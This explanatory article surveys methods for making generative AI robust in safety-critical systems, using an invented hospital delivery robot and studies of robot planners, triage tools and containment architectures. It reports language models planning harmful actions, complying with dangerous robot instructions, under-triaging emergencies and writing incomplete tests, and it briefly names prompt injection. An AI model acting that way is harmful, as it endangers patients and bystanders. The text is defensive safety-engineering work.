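# Design and deployment methodologies for reliable, robust generative AI in safety-critical applications

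## What robustness means when generative AI can cause physical harm

Generative AI produces new content, such as text, code, images, plans or motor commands, from patterns it has learned in data. Engineers now build it into road vehicles, robots, clinical tools and systems that support plant operators, where a wrong output can injure someone. A design and deployment methodology for such a system is an ordered set of steps, from the first design decision to retirement, meant to keep the system safe when inputs vary, surroundings change, or people use it in ways its designers did not expect.

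Most of this technology rests on foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and other engineers then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the language model, which generates text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. An ordinary language model can't output movements, so engineers give it a set of commands ("move to this position", "close the gripper"), and conventional software turns each command into a sequence of movements. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had six leading language models operate a pair of real robot arms this way.

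An application is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Many such applications are also human cyber-physical systems, in which software, networks, physical machinery and people act on one another. TU Wien Informatics' *RobustifAI Launch!* (2025) ranks these systems as the most demanding setting for robust generative AI because their effects are physical and immediate and they must respond to people in real time. For example, someone standing next to a moving robot arm may have less time to recognize an error than someone reading a chatbot's answer.

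In an invented example, a hospital delivery robot takes spoken requests from staff and patients. Speech recognition turns each request into text. A language model receives the text, a map of the ward and a list of actions the robot can take (drive to a room, pick up a tray, hand it over, wait, call a nurse), and writes a plan using only those actions. Conventional control software then carries out the plan through the motors. The language model does not control the motors directly, but its plan determines which patient receives the tray.

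*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested a simulated robot similar to this invented one. The study had 72 language models plan the actions of a robot in a patient room, with 11 skills to choose from, and gave them 270 harmful instructions. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of their responses. They refused crude instructions, such as smashing hospital equipment, more often than plausible ones, such as ignoring an alarm or adjusting a device. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. The simulation stopped at the plan, another language model graded the responses, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in nearly all the models, so the figures measure planning under those settings, not injuries on a ward.

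### Reliability, robustness and safety

People use these three words almost interchangeably, but in engineering they mean different things. Reliability is how consistently a system does its required job over a stated period under stated conditions. This follows the standard definition, which *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) also takes as its starting point. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. For the invented robot, somebody has to decide whether a tray arriving 20 minutes late counts as a failure, and on which wards and at what hours the claim holds.

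Robustness is stability under change. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out that the term means little until one specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must survive. They criticise a standard already used in Europe that describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which is too general to test. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metric or threshold.

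*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) adopts the safety engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. In *Communications of the ACM*, Nancy Leveson uses a gun to show how this differs from reliability. A gun fired in an empty desert is both reliable and safe, but if it is fired in a crowded mall, it is just as reliable and no longer safe.

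A robot planner can fail in the same way. Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot puts the knife on the table every time, in any light and however the person words the request, so it is reliable and robust at putting things down. It is also unsafe, because the child can reach the table. A safe plan would have the robot open the drawer, put the knife in, and close the drawer.

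The example comes from Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, who built 12,279 planning tasks with hidden dangers of this type and ran 23 models on a hard subset of 1,044. A program, not a human or an AI judge, checked whether each plan triggered a danger. The best planner failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks and produced a dangerous one on 28.3%. The researchers separate two abilities. Let F be the share of tasks on which the plan reaches its goal, and SI the share on which the model avoids the danger, whether or not the plan would work. The share S of plans that both work and are safe is then very nearly a product:

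S ≈ F × SI

For the best planner this gives 0.996 × 0.716, or about 71%. Under this formula, bigger models can look safer than they are. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in F but only 4.5 in SI, so most of the additional safe plans replaced plans that had not worked at all. Three proprietary reasoning models had distinctly higher SI, between 71% and 81%, though the researchers could not tell which part of the models' training was responsible.

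Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones plan much better. Leet and colleagues tested whether newer models also refuse dangerous work. They told six models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster and a lithium power bank into a pot of water. Across 20 trials per task, no model refused any of the three more than once. Four of the six refused in most trials when told to stab a baby doll. The sample is small, and the result counts refusals, not completed actions. Still, this behaviour would have scored well on a test that only measured how dependably the models follow instructions.

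Safety can be treated as part of reliability by writing rules such as "keep knives away from children" into a robot's required job, so that an unsafe robot is also an unreliable one. But this only covers hazards that somebody thought of in advance, and harm usually comes from those that nobody did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) partly takes this approach, counting safety as a dimension of reliability beside consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability score, however, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

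An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which builds on Leveson's work, gives the example of AI weather prediction in aviation, where unreliable output need not endanger anyone if the surrounding system keeps it from becoming a hazard. The invented robot could misidentify beds quite often and still harm nobody if a bedside scanner compares the patient's wristband with the label and keeps the tray locked when they differ.

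### Technical, operational and user robustness

Tamponi and colleagues ask "robust to what?" The question has three broad answers in systems that involve people and machines. The European research project RobustifAI uses the same three-way division, according to its entry in the EU database CORDIS.

Technical robustness means that a model's output stays acceptable when its input varies, is noisy or is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues found a clear failure when they added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the list from which a model could build its plan, leaving the task and its danger unchanged. The rate of safe plans fell by 37.9%, partly because fewer plans worked and partly because the models missed more dangers. With the invented robot, noise from a rattling trolley might cause "bed fifteen" to reach the language model as "bed fifty". A robust system would detect that the ward has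 no bed fifty, or ask for confirmation.

Operational robustness means that the system stays safe when its surroundings, components, data sources or model version change or fail. In a classic failure from before generative AI, engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software in Ariane 5, which led to an explosion and the loss of the payload. Leveson notes that the software had been perfectly safe in Ariane 4. A hospital could make a similar mistake by renumbering its rooms without updating its robot's map. The robot could then process a request and plan correctly but still drive to the wrong patient.

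User robustness means that the system stays safe when people phrase things differently, misunderstand it, trust it too much or misuse it. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. In their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of true emergencies. In some conditions, a friend or relative played the symptoms down. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), such remarks shifted the advice markedly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7), although the patient was just as ill. The invented robot would need user robustness when a patient says, "The nurse told me I could have my tablets early," and when a nurse stops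 checking the trays because the robot has been right for months.

The three categories overlap. A rephrased request is both a variation in the input and a user action, so different teams will classify it differently. Either way, somebody needs to test for it, because robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to another. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on office-type tasks while making software tools fail at random or changing the format of the tools' data, and most models coped well. Many of the same models did poorly when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

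### Why established safety engineering struggles

Safety engineers have long experience with software that controls dangerous machinery. But their methods assume explicit specifications, predictable interfaces, traceable execution and independently checkable correctness, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). Foundation models make all four assumptions harder to meet.

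The most serious loss is the specification. In an ordinary braking controller, an engineer has written down when the brake must engage, and a colleague can dispute the rule. Nobody wrote a rule about knives and children into a language model, so its behavior around them comes from examples. Leveson holds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements rather than faulty code. If that is right, a component without written requirements leaves reviewers without the document they most need. Analysts using Leveson's method, STAMP, look for hazards by tracing which parts of a system control which others and what feedback they receive. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the method needs changes for AI systems, whose specifications are often learned from examples. Engineers can still write requirements for the system around the model, such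 as the requirement for a bedside scanner.

Outputs also vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the setting for deliberate randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it, and still got different results. The remaining variation comes from the computing itself, such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing server load. To measure consistency, they average (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. Four successes in five give 0.36. Five successes and five failures both give 1, so a high score doesn't mean the system succeeds at its tasks. Consistency is still useful to an engineer because it means test results will hold in later runs.

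Foundation models are also hard to inspect. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) notes that standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software require structured evidence and traceability. With conventional code, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that exercise them. A foundation model consists of a vast number of numerical parameters, and no single parameter contains the instruction to keep the fire door clear. Mathematical proof is not an easy substitute, because it runs into severe scaling problems when engineers apply it directly to large models, according to Zheng and colleagues.

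The hospital may not control which model its robot uses. If the robot calls a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier can replace that model, and the evidence the hospital gathered on the old version no longer applies to the robot on the ward. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want tests repeated over time, even when nothing seems to have changed.

Finally, the errors look like correct answers. A broken sensor often produces an impossible reading, which makes the fault easy to spot, but a language model that picks the wrong bed writes the plan in its usual format, and the control software executes it. The model's confidence is only a partial guide. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, recent models' ratings matched their average success better than older models' did, but on one of the two test sets they were no better at distinguishing successes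 from failures. *Assured Autonomy* (2025) concludes that generative systems need more formal structure and more explicit constraints as their autonomy grows.

### Inside the running system, or helping to build it

Besides working as part of a machine, generative models can assist engineers in safety-critical work. Writing and testing robot software takes a great deal of expert labour, and *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes generative AI as an emerging remedy for that bottleneck. Zheng and colleagues expect models to extract requirements from documents, identify missing assumptions and propose test scenarios.

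The two jobs call for different precautions. A model inside the robot acts while people are nearby, and there may be a second or less to catch a mistake, whereas an engineer can take a week to check a test plan that a model has drafted. That extra time makes the assistant's job safer only if someone does the checking. *Watchdogs and Oracles* warns against accepting model-written properties or predictions at face value, and Zheng and colleagues ask engineers to check drafts for internal consistency, for links to the system's requirements and for agreement with how the system really behaves. Suppose the maker of the delivery robot lets a language model write the speech tests, and the model leaves out patients who slur their words after a stroke. The robot passes, every robot the maker ships has the same gap, and the test report doesn't show it.

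## Published methodologies and the structure they share

Since mid-2025, several groups have published methodologies, or plans for one, intended to fill these gaps. RobustifAI is a research project that aims to deliver a methodology by 2028. ELFMo is a published procedure for managing a generative AI product from first idea to retirement. The Foundation Model Assurance Stack is a research agenda for vehicles and robots, and a survey from Texas A&M University offers a way to examine an AI agent one stage at a time. None of them yet includes results from a team that followed the whole procedure on a safety-critical product.

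### RobustifAI

RobustifAI is a three-year, €9.3 million EU project that started on 1 June 2025 and reaches its halfway point in December 2026. Its 18 partners include Siemens, Thales, Collins Aerospace and the German Aerospace Center. TU Wien Informatics reports that only three of 131 proposals won funding in its round. The funding terms, in CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, called for systems that work outside ideal conditions and indicate when they have reached their limits.

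CORDIS lists three lines of work for the project. One is to understand what people need from a system, express it precisely and embed it in the neural model. In the invented hospital, patients might want the delivery robot to say their name and wait for an answer before handing over a tray, and engineers would train the language model to plan that way. Another is to combine neural models with symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules or logic that people can read and check. For example, a rule could keep the tray locked until the wristband and label match. The last is to adapt to changing environments and different users, such as a renumbered ward or a patient with a strong accent.

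The axes affect one another, although CORDIS describes them as orthogonal. For example, an adapted model needs new tests, and the project's public descriptions don't explain who would run them or when.

Siemens leads the work on applications, according to *New Horizon Europe project RobustifAI*, and the three test cases are autonomous vehicles, service robots and cybersecurity. Hebrew University (2025), another partner, also mentions healthcare and smart manufacturing as target settings, but neither is a test case.

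Results from the RobustifAI project are hard to find so far. In September 2026, its CORDIS results page, *Robustifying Generative AI Through Human-Centric Integration of Neural and Symbolic Methods*, showed no deliverables or publications, but it also displayed a search error, so the gap may be partly technical. The *RobustifAI* page at Chalmers, a Swedish university, was last updated in January 2026 and has an empty publications section. However, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a June paper on training by trial, error and reward, lists the project's grant in its acknowledgements.

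The public descriptions name technical, operational and user robustness without defining them. The closest to a definition is the topic list for a RobustifAI workshop at IJCAI-ECAI in August 2026. It places noisy training data, made-up answers and prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input to hijack it) under technical robustness, and fine-tuning, monitoring, stress testing and secure deployment under operational robustness. The user category includes misuse, fairness and human safeguards, along with requirements engineering and assurance cases, which many engineers would expect to cover all three categories.

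A list of topics doesn't set pass criteria for testing. RobustifAI has not publicly answered Tamponi and colleagues' question, "robust to what?", for any of its test cases. For the vehicles, an answer would have to specify which weather and sensor faults they must withstand and how far their performance may drop. The funding conditions require quantitative indicators and benchmarks, so these figures may come later. The organizers of the RobustifAI workshop still treat how to evaluate robustness beyond narrow benchmarks as an open question.

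### The ELFMo lifecycle

*LFM Ecosystem Documentation and ELFMo Methodology* (Bornoff, Raatikainen and colleagues, February 2026) describes a much more complete procedure. It arranges the earlier results of the ELFMo project (Engineering Large Foundational Models for Enterprise Integration) into one lifecycle, without adding new algorithms or tools. The lifecycle has nine development stages and six operation stages, which teams can repeat or overlap. The document's examples come mostly from offices and call centres.

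The team first defines the use case by writing down the problem, the role of the users, the consequences of a wrong output and the ways someone could misuse the system. It can reject or postpone generative AI if a simpler or more predictable method is good enough. A hospital whose staff order only four kinds of delivery, for instance, might fit the example robot with four buttons instead. If the project continues, this stage produces a problem statement, an initial risk profile and criteria for success.

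KPI selection turns those criteria into measurements called key performance indicators. In one example, a call-centre assistant should shorten calls by 12% to 18%, and it succeeds only if customers remain at least as willing to recommend the company. Two other types of indicator suit safety better. Key risk indicators show whether a danger remains within its limit, and key control indicators show whether a safeguard works. For the invented robot, a risk indicator could be the number of arrivals at the wrong bed per thousand deliveries, and a control indicator could be the share of those arrivals in which the tray stayed locked.

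During architecture design, the team decides where the model runs, what data it receives and which parts of the system other parts may trust. The team also assigns each safeguard an owner and a measure of its effectiveness. During model shortlisting, which comes next, the team records why it included or excluded each candidate. During model benchmarking, it compares the candidates on tasks from the intended use, because public benchmarks rarely match that use.

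During data preparation, the team records where its data came from and links each dataset to model versions and outputs. Tuning and adaptation starts with the least invasive methods, such as rewording the model's instructions or giving it documents to consult. The team retrains parts of the model only if the measured benefit justifies the added cost and risk. During evaluation, the team compares the adapted system with its requirements and sets a baseline for later monitoring. The last development stage, assurance and governance, covers documentation, misuse prevention and audits, and continues for as long as the product is in use.

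Operation begins with packaging and integration, in which engineers wrap the model in conventional software with fixed logic so that they can replace the model without rebuilding the rest. In functional testing and regression, they repeat earlier tests when the model, its instructions, its data or an outside service changes, and they test more thoroughly where a failure would do more harm. They deploy gradually, for instance through a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes live inputs but nothing acts on its outputs.

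KPI monitoring tracks the model, the surrounding system and the business results. Bornoff and colleagues want explicit triggers, such as low model confidence or a frustrated customer, that force the system to defer to a person. The system then only drafts a suggestion, and the person's answer can become training data. During continuous improvement, the team acts on the monitoring results and compares its model with newer ones. Finally, it revalidates the product or retires it.

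This way of deferring suits a call centre, where the customer can wait. If the hypothetical robot meets an oncoming bed halfway through a doorway, it also needs a safe position to move to while somebody decides. Low confidence is a weak trigger on its own, because a model can be wrong with high confidence.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Zheng and colleagues start from how information moves through a vehicle or robot. It passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical movement, and it can lose meaning at every boundary between these stages. A high benchmark score for one model therefore doesn't establish that the whole system is safe. Their Foundation Model Assurance Stack, which they published in October 2026 after discussions at a research seminar, has three pillars and a runtime layer.

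The pillar on foundation models as assistive components covers how engineers build the system. The models interpret scenes and help with planning but do not control the machine directly. They also help maintain a symbolic world model, a machine-readable record of objects, their positions and the limits that apply to them. For the invented robot, the record might list corridor B as blocked and tray 7 as belonging to bed 15. Engineers can write rules and tests about those entries much more easily than about camera pixels.

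In the testing and validation pillar, engineers look for failures by generating scenarios and checking whether the system's behaviour conforms to a written specification. In the verification pillar, they prove properties of components that are small enough for proof, then turn those properties into monitors and limits. One such property is a contract, which states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must then deliver. The runtime layer uses a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger.

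The links between these parts are the main contribution. When testers find a failure, the verifiers go back and correct a contract, and testers use the verifiers' constraints to decide where to look. Testing also provides the alarm thresholds for the runtime monitor.

The stack is a research agenda, and the open problems Zheng and colleagues list include writing good specifications, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping the symbolic record accurate. An inaccurate record could undermine the proofs. If the robot's camera misses a patient's foot, the foot won't be in the record, and the robot could hit the foot even though the proof that the robot avoids everything in the record is valid. The stack also has no pillar for the people who supervise or use the machine.

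### The ten-point agent workflow

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, often by using other software. In their July 2026 survey of critical systems, Al-Refai and colleagues divide an agent's work into ten stages: perception, reasoning, planning, tool use, communication, memory update, validation, action, monitoring and audit. They intend the stages as a way to analyse agents, not as a required design. The stages cover what happens while the agent works, whereas ELFMo covers the life of the product.

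Five requirements apply throughout: safety, robustness and reliability, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. For each one, the analyst identifies the failure that matters, the mechanism that deals with it, and the evidence that the mechanism works. For safety at the validation stage of the invented robot, the failure is delivering a tray to the wrong patient, the mechanism is the wristband scanner, and the evidence could be the share of deliberately mismatched trays that the scanner kept locked in trials.

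Al-Refai and colleagues also rated nine classes of agent architecture for safety. Four received a "low", two a "low-medium" and two a "medium". Only secure execution architectures, which separate the model that reasons from the software that has permission to act, received a "high". Those designs are more complex and may limit what the agent can do on its own. The ratings are the researchers' judgement of how explicitly each design supports safety, not a measure of how often it fails.

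| Proposal | Part of the life cycle | Kinds of robustness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustifAI | Design and deployment; no public sequence of steps | Names all three | Individual papers; no collected deliverables |
| ELFMo | First idea to retirement | Mainly operational, with some technical and user measures | Methods and examples from earlier project documents |
| Foundation Model Assurance Stack | Construction, testing, verification and operation | Technical and operational | Arguments and earlier research on components |
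| Ten-point agent workflow | Each run of the agent, from perception to audit | Mainly technical and operational; some human oversight and misuse | Literature survey with qualitative ratings |

### The common sequence

The proposals use different vocabularies, but together they imply a common sequence of eight steps:

1. Requirements: the team decides whether to use a generative model, identifies the hazards and writes down what the system must and must not do.
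2. Adaptation: the team chooses a model and adjusts it to the task.
3. Checking: conventional software compares the model's outputs with explicit rules before anything acts on them.
4. Runtime protection: monitors watch the running system and switch to a safe fallback.
5. Testing: the team looks for failures in the parts and in the whole.
6. Human use: the team decides who supervises the system, what they see and when they must take over.
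7. Release: the system goes into service in stages, and the team watches it for changes.
8. Safety argument: the team assembles the evidence into a case that a reviewer can challenge.

No single proposal covers every step in depth. ELFMo is most detailed on requirements, adaptation and release, while the Foundation Model Assurance Stack is most detailed on checking, runtime protection and testing. The steps also don't follow a strict sequence. ELFMo puts architecture before the choice of model, and a team has to collect evidence for the safety argument from the first step, because it can't reconstruct later why it dismissed a hazard.

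The team also returns to earlier steps when testing or use reveals a problem. Suppose tests show that the invented robot drives through a fire door during an alarm. The team adds a rule that forbids it, and the robot now stops in the doorway and blocks the exit. The team then has to change the fallback so that the robot moves aside, add "keep exits clear" to the requirements and repeat the tests. After release, the team may learn that nurses bypass the scanner because wet wristbands don't scan, which is both a problem of human use and a hazard missing from the original list.

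Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, add conditions on who does this work when engineers themselves use generative AI. They take three principles from certification: a human must be responsible for every engineering decision, people outside the design team must check the result, and ethical, legal and social concerns must be considered from the start. They recommend treating each automated step as a potential loss of control unless someone can formally justify that it is correct. This is a vision paper with no experiment, but the principle of independent checking recurs among practitioners.

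### What practitioners report

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Six worked in safety-critical or regulated fields, including telecoms, defence, driver assistance and underwater vehicles. Eight came from enterprise software, three from the public sector and one from aviation crew planning. The researchers chose interviewees for variety and experience, partly through their own professional networks, so the sample can't show how common a view is. The interviews were mostly about using AI to build software, though some interviewees also put models inside their products.

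A software architect for driver assistance systems has a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous driving. The architect told the interviewers that "we don't have the tools or methodologies to have assurance cases" and that methods trail deployment by two, three or four steps. This is one person's estimate, and nobody measured the gap. The architect therefore plans to collect evidence across the next four or five software releases instead of trying to verify each one completely.

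Other interviews suggest the same. A government technology lead said that about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while the organization was still writing its policies. In enterprise software, the amount of AI output that people have to check is growing faster than their capacity to review it.

In one incident, engineers extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without repeating its controlled test cycle. The vehicle was in a controlled environment when it went off course after the third obstacle and its kill switch triggered. The consultant who described the incident blamed the skipped tests, not the autonomy.

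### Trusting the model or building around it

The main disagreement is over whether engineers should try to make the model itself trustworthy or treat it as untrusted and build protection around it.

Zheng and colleagues take the system-centred side. They would not make the foundation model the trusted core of a physical system, because its behaviour is so hard to specify and prove. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) supports this view, noting that even a well-aligned model can become part of an unsafe system through its tools, its memory or a long chain of steps. Safeguards that don't depend on the model's good behaviour also make the model less disruptive to replace.

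Some interviewees already work this way, and Bosch and colleagues call the approach containment-based trust. The government lead's team masks personal data before it reaches any language model. A telecoms architect insists that one AI system should write the code and a separate one should write the guardrails, since otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should." Al-Refai and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that learn from automated evaluations. If the evaluator is also a language model, its mistakes can reinforce the agent's. This concern also applies to ELFMo's benchmarking, which allows language models as judges.

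*Assured Autonomy* makes the strongest case among these works for building constraints into the model. Instructions in a prompt can't enforce a limit, and a training penalty only discourages violations. An external checker can reject a bad output, but the model is then merely a source of proposals. The alternative is a flow-based generator, which follows the equation

dX/dt = v(X, t)

Here X is the output as it forms, for example a route written as a list of numbers, and v is a learned rule for how X moves at each moment t. The only randomness is in the starting point, so engineers can record that point and replay the output exactly. If X starts inside the permitted region and they design v so that it never carries X out, every output stays inside that region. *Assured Autonomy* presents this as a design pattern and does not claim that it performs better than other generators.

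The method suits limits that engineers can write as equations, such as speed, capacity or distance from a wall. A requirement like "keep knives away from children" is harder to enforce because the system must first recognize the child. External rules have the same weakness, since they also depend on the output of learned perception. *Assured Autonomy* itself keeps monitoring, fallbacks and human escalation around the generator, so the practical dispute is over how much to rely on each layer.

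Containment requires duplicate models, separate data stores and more complex infrastructure, as Bosch and colleagues note. It can also make a machine safe but not very useful. A perfect filter on the best planner in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would have prevented the harm but left more than a quarter of the tasks undone. Protection around the model is still the better foundation for a safety argument today, because engineers can test it and sometimes prove that it works. A better model also helps, both by completing more tasks and by avoiding dangers that no rule covers.

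## Deciding whether to use a generative model and writing the requirements

Safeguards around a model cost money and can fail, so a team first has to decide whether the job needs a generative model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises operators to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they consider AI. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as power stations and, by the agencies' definition, delivery robots. The agencies write that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such settings, because they can make up plausible answers. Operators that do use AI should set performance and safety thresholds below which a conventional system takes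 over again. The American Hospital Association (2025) considers the guidance useful for hospital systems such as energy control, ventilation and life safety.

Whether the invented delivery robot fits this advice depends on whether its language model makes safety decisions. The model's choice of bed is a safety decision if the tray unlocks as soon as the robot arrives. If the tray unlocks only when a bedside scanner matches the wristband to the label, the scanner makes the safety decision and the model just chooses where the robot drives.

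The hospital should also count how many requests need a language model. Suppose its records show that 920 of 1,000 daily requests are for one of four standard deliveries. Four buttons and a fixed program can handle those, leaving the language model with 80 requests such as "take Mrs Lind her lunch after physiotherapy, but don't wake her". A fixed program is the better choice for the whole job if staff can list almost every request in advance, or if nothing could catch a wrong plan before it hurt somebody.

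### Matching rigour to risk

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers, combines two ratings to decide how much evidence a model needs. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be.

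In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose and which must stay under observation for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other example, an AI camera system checks the fill volume of vials of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could cause a medication error, so the consequence is also high, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch as well. That lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium. The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria and more detailed documentation for high-risk models.

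For the hypothetical robot, the consequence is high in any design because the wrong medicine can kill. The wristband scanner reduces the risk to medium by lowering the model's influence, but no safeguard of this kind can reduce it to low. If nurses start to bypass the scanner, the risk becomes high again, even though the model hasn't changed.

Alexander (2026), a senior lecturer at the University of York, also scales effort to risk in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, but is much more cautious about machines that act. Alexander thinks that turning spoken instructions into a car's movements could be extremely dangerous, because safe behaviour would then depend on a technology with almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software has relied on. Laboratory research, industry standards and specialised safety analysis should come first, in Alexander's view.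 The invented robot is close to this example, so its makers can answer the objection only by showing that nobody gets hurt when the language model is wrong. To show that, they have to know in advance how a wrong output could hurt someone.

### Giving AI a role in each piece of engineering work

The robot's makers also have to decide where AI may help build it. A project contains very different kinds of work, so a single yes-or-no decision is too coarse. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) divides a project into units of work and assigns each unit one form of AI participation and one form of assurance.

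| Type | What AI does | How the team accepts the result | Example from building the invented robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes the output | A deterministic program checks it against an approved formal rule | A ward map file, if a program can check that every room has a route to it |
| B | Writes the output | A score passes a threshold that the team calibrated on a sample of similar cases | Labels for thousands of recorded requests |
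| C, adjudicate | Drafts the output | An authorised person accepts or rejects it | The nurses' user guide |
| C, assist | Gives advice | An authorised person does the work | How close the robot may come to a bed |
| D | Nothing | An established deterministic tool does the work | Braking distances |
| E | Nothing | People usually do the work | Interviews with patients |

Tan's procedure considers the options in a fixed order. The team keeps an established tool unless AI adds a justifiable benefit (D). If AI can't help or isn't allowed to, people do the work (E). If AI can help but its output isn't allowed to become the final product, the team uses it only for advice. In the remaining cases AI may write the final product, and the team uses a deterministic checker if it has one (A), a calibrated threshold if it has that instead (B), and otherwise a person's decision. The checker must already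 exist. If the evidence for the chosen arrangement is incomplete, the team keeps its existing process without AI.

The letters are not grades, because each type guarantees something different. With a sound checker, every output that passes Type A satisfies the formal rule. Type B gives only a statistical promise:

P(η ≤ α and coverage ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

Here η is the error rate among accepted outputs and coverage is the share of outputs that the threshold accepts. With α = 1%, c = 60% and δ = 5%, the team can be 95% confident that at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong and that the threshold accepts at least 60%. Without the condition on coverage, a threshold that rejected everything would pass. Type C guarantees only that an authorised person released the work. That person may still be wrong, and people often accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

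Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Of 17 units of work, one was Type A, six were Type D, and ten relied on a person's judgement, with AI drafting in four and advising in six. In the Type A unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that draws the spar, and the result passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. As Tan points out, one success does not show how often the model would succeed. The study covers one workflow by one author, so it shows that a team can carry out the procedure but not that the procedure makes aircraft safer.

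### Hazard analysis, from losses to constraints

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis technique that Leveson built on STAMP. STPA suits generative components because it works backwards from the harm, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the model works internally. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, sets out four steps.

The first step is to define the purpose. The analyst asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value and rewrites each value as a loss. For the invented robot, patients value their health, so one loss is "injury or death of a person" (L-1). They also value their privacy, so another is "disclosure of a patient's medical information" (L-2). The analyst then lists the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

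- H-1: The robot gives a patient a tray meant for someone else [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The robot moves within reach of a person faster than it can stop [L-1].
- H-3: The robot blocks an escape route or the path of a bed [L-1].

"Speech recognition fails" doesn't belong on this list because it is a possible cause of H-1, and listing causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. The handbook also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should define what unsafe means. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes "the robot must release a tray only to the patient it is meant for". A second constraint limits the harm if the first is violated: "if a patient receives the wrong tray, the robot must alert a nurse at once".

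In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. In the hospital, staff and patients instruct the language model, which sends a plan to the control software, which drives the motors. Feedback includes the camera images, the scanner's result and the position on the map.

In the third step, the analyst examines each command for ways it can cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine learning, uses a checklist of six such ways. The table applies this checklist to one of the invented robot's commands, "hand over the tray". The third column is part of the fourth step, when the analyst looks for causes.

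| The command is | What happens | A possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | A diabetic patient's meal never leaves the robot | The model treats silence as a refusal | Without a handover within two minutes, the robot calls a nurse |
| Incorrect | The wrong patient gets the tray | Two patients swapped beds and the ward list is out of date | The tray stays locked unless wristband and label match |
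| Mistimed | A patient eats shortly before an operation | The model can't see the surgery list | The robot checks the fasting list immediately before handover |
| In the wrong order | The tray unlocks in the corridor | The plan lists "unlock" before "drive" | The lock opens only at a bed |
| Prolonged | The arm pushes the tray into the patient's chest | The arm has no sensor for contact | The arm stops at a set force |
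| Stopped early | Hot soup falls on the patient | The software mistakes a touch for a grip | The gripper opens only when the patient holds the weight |

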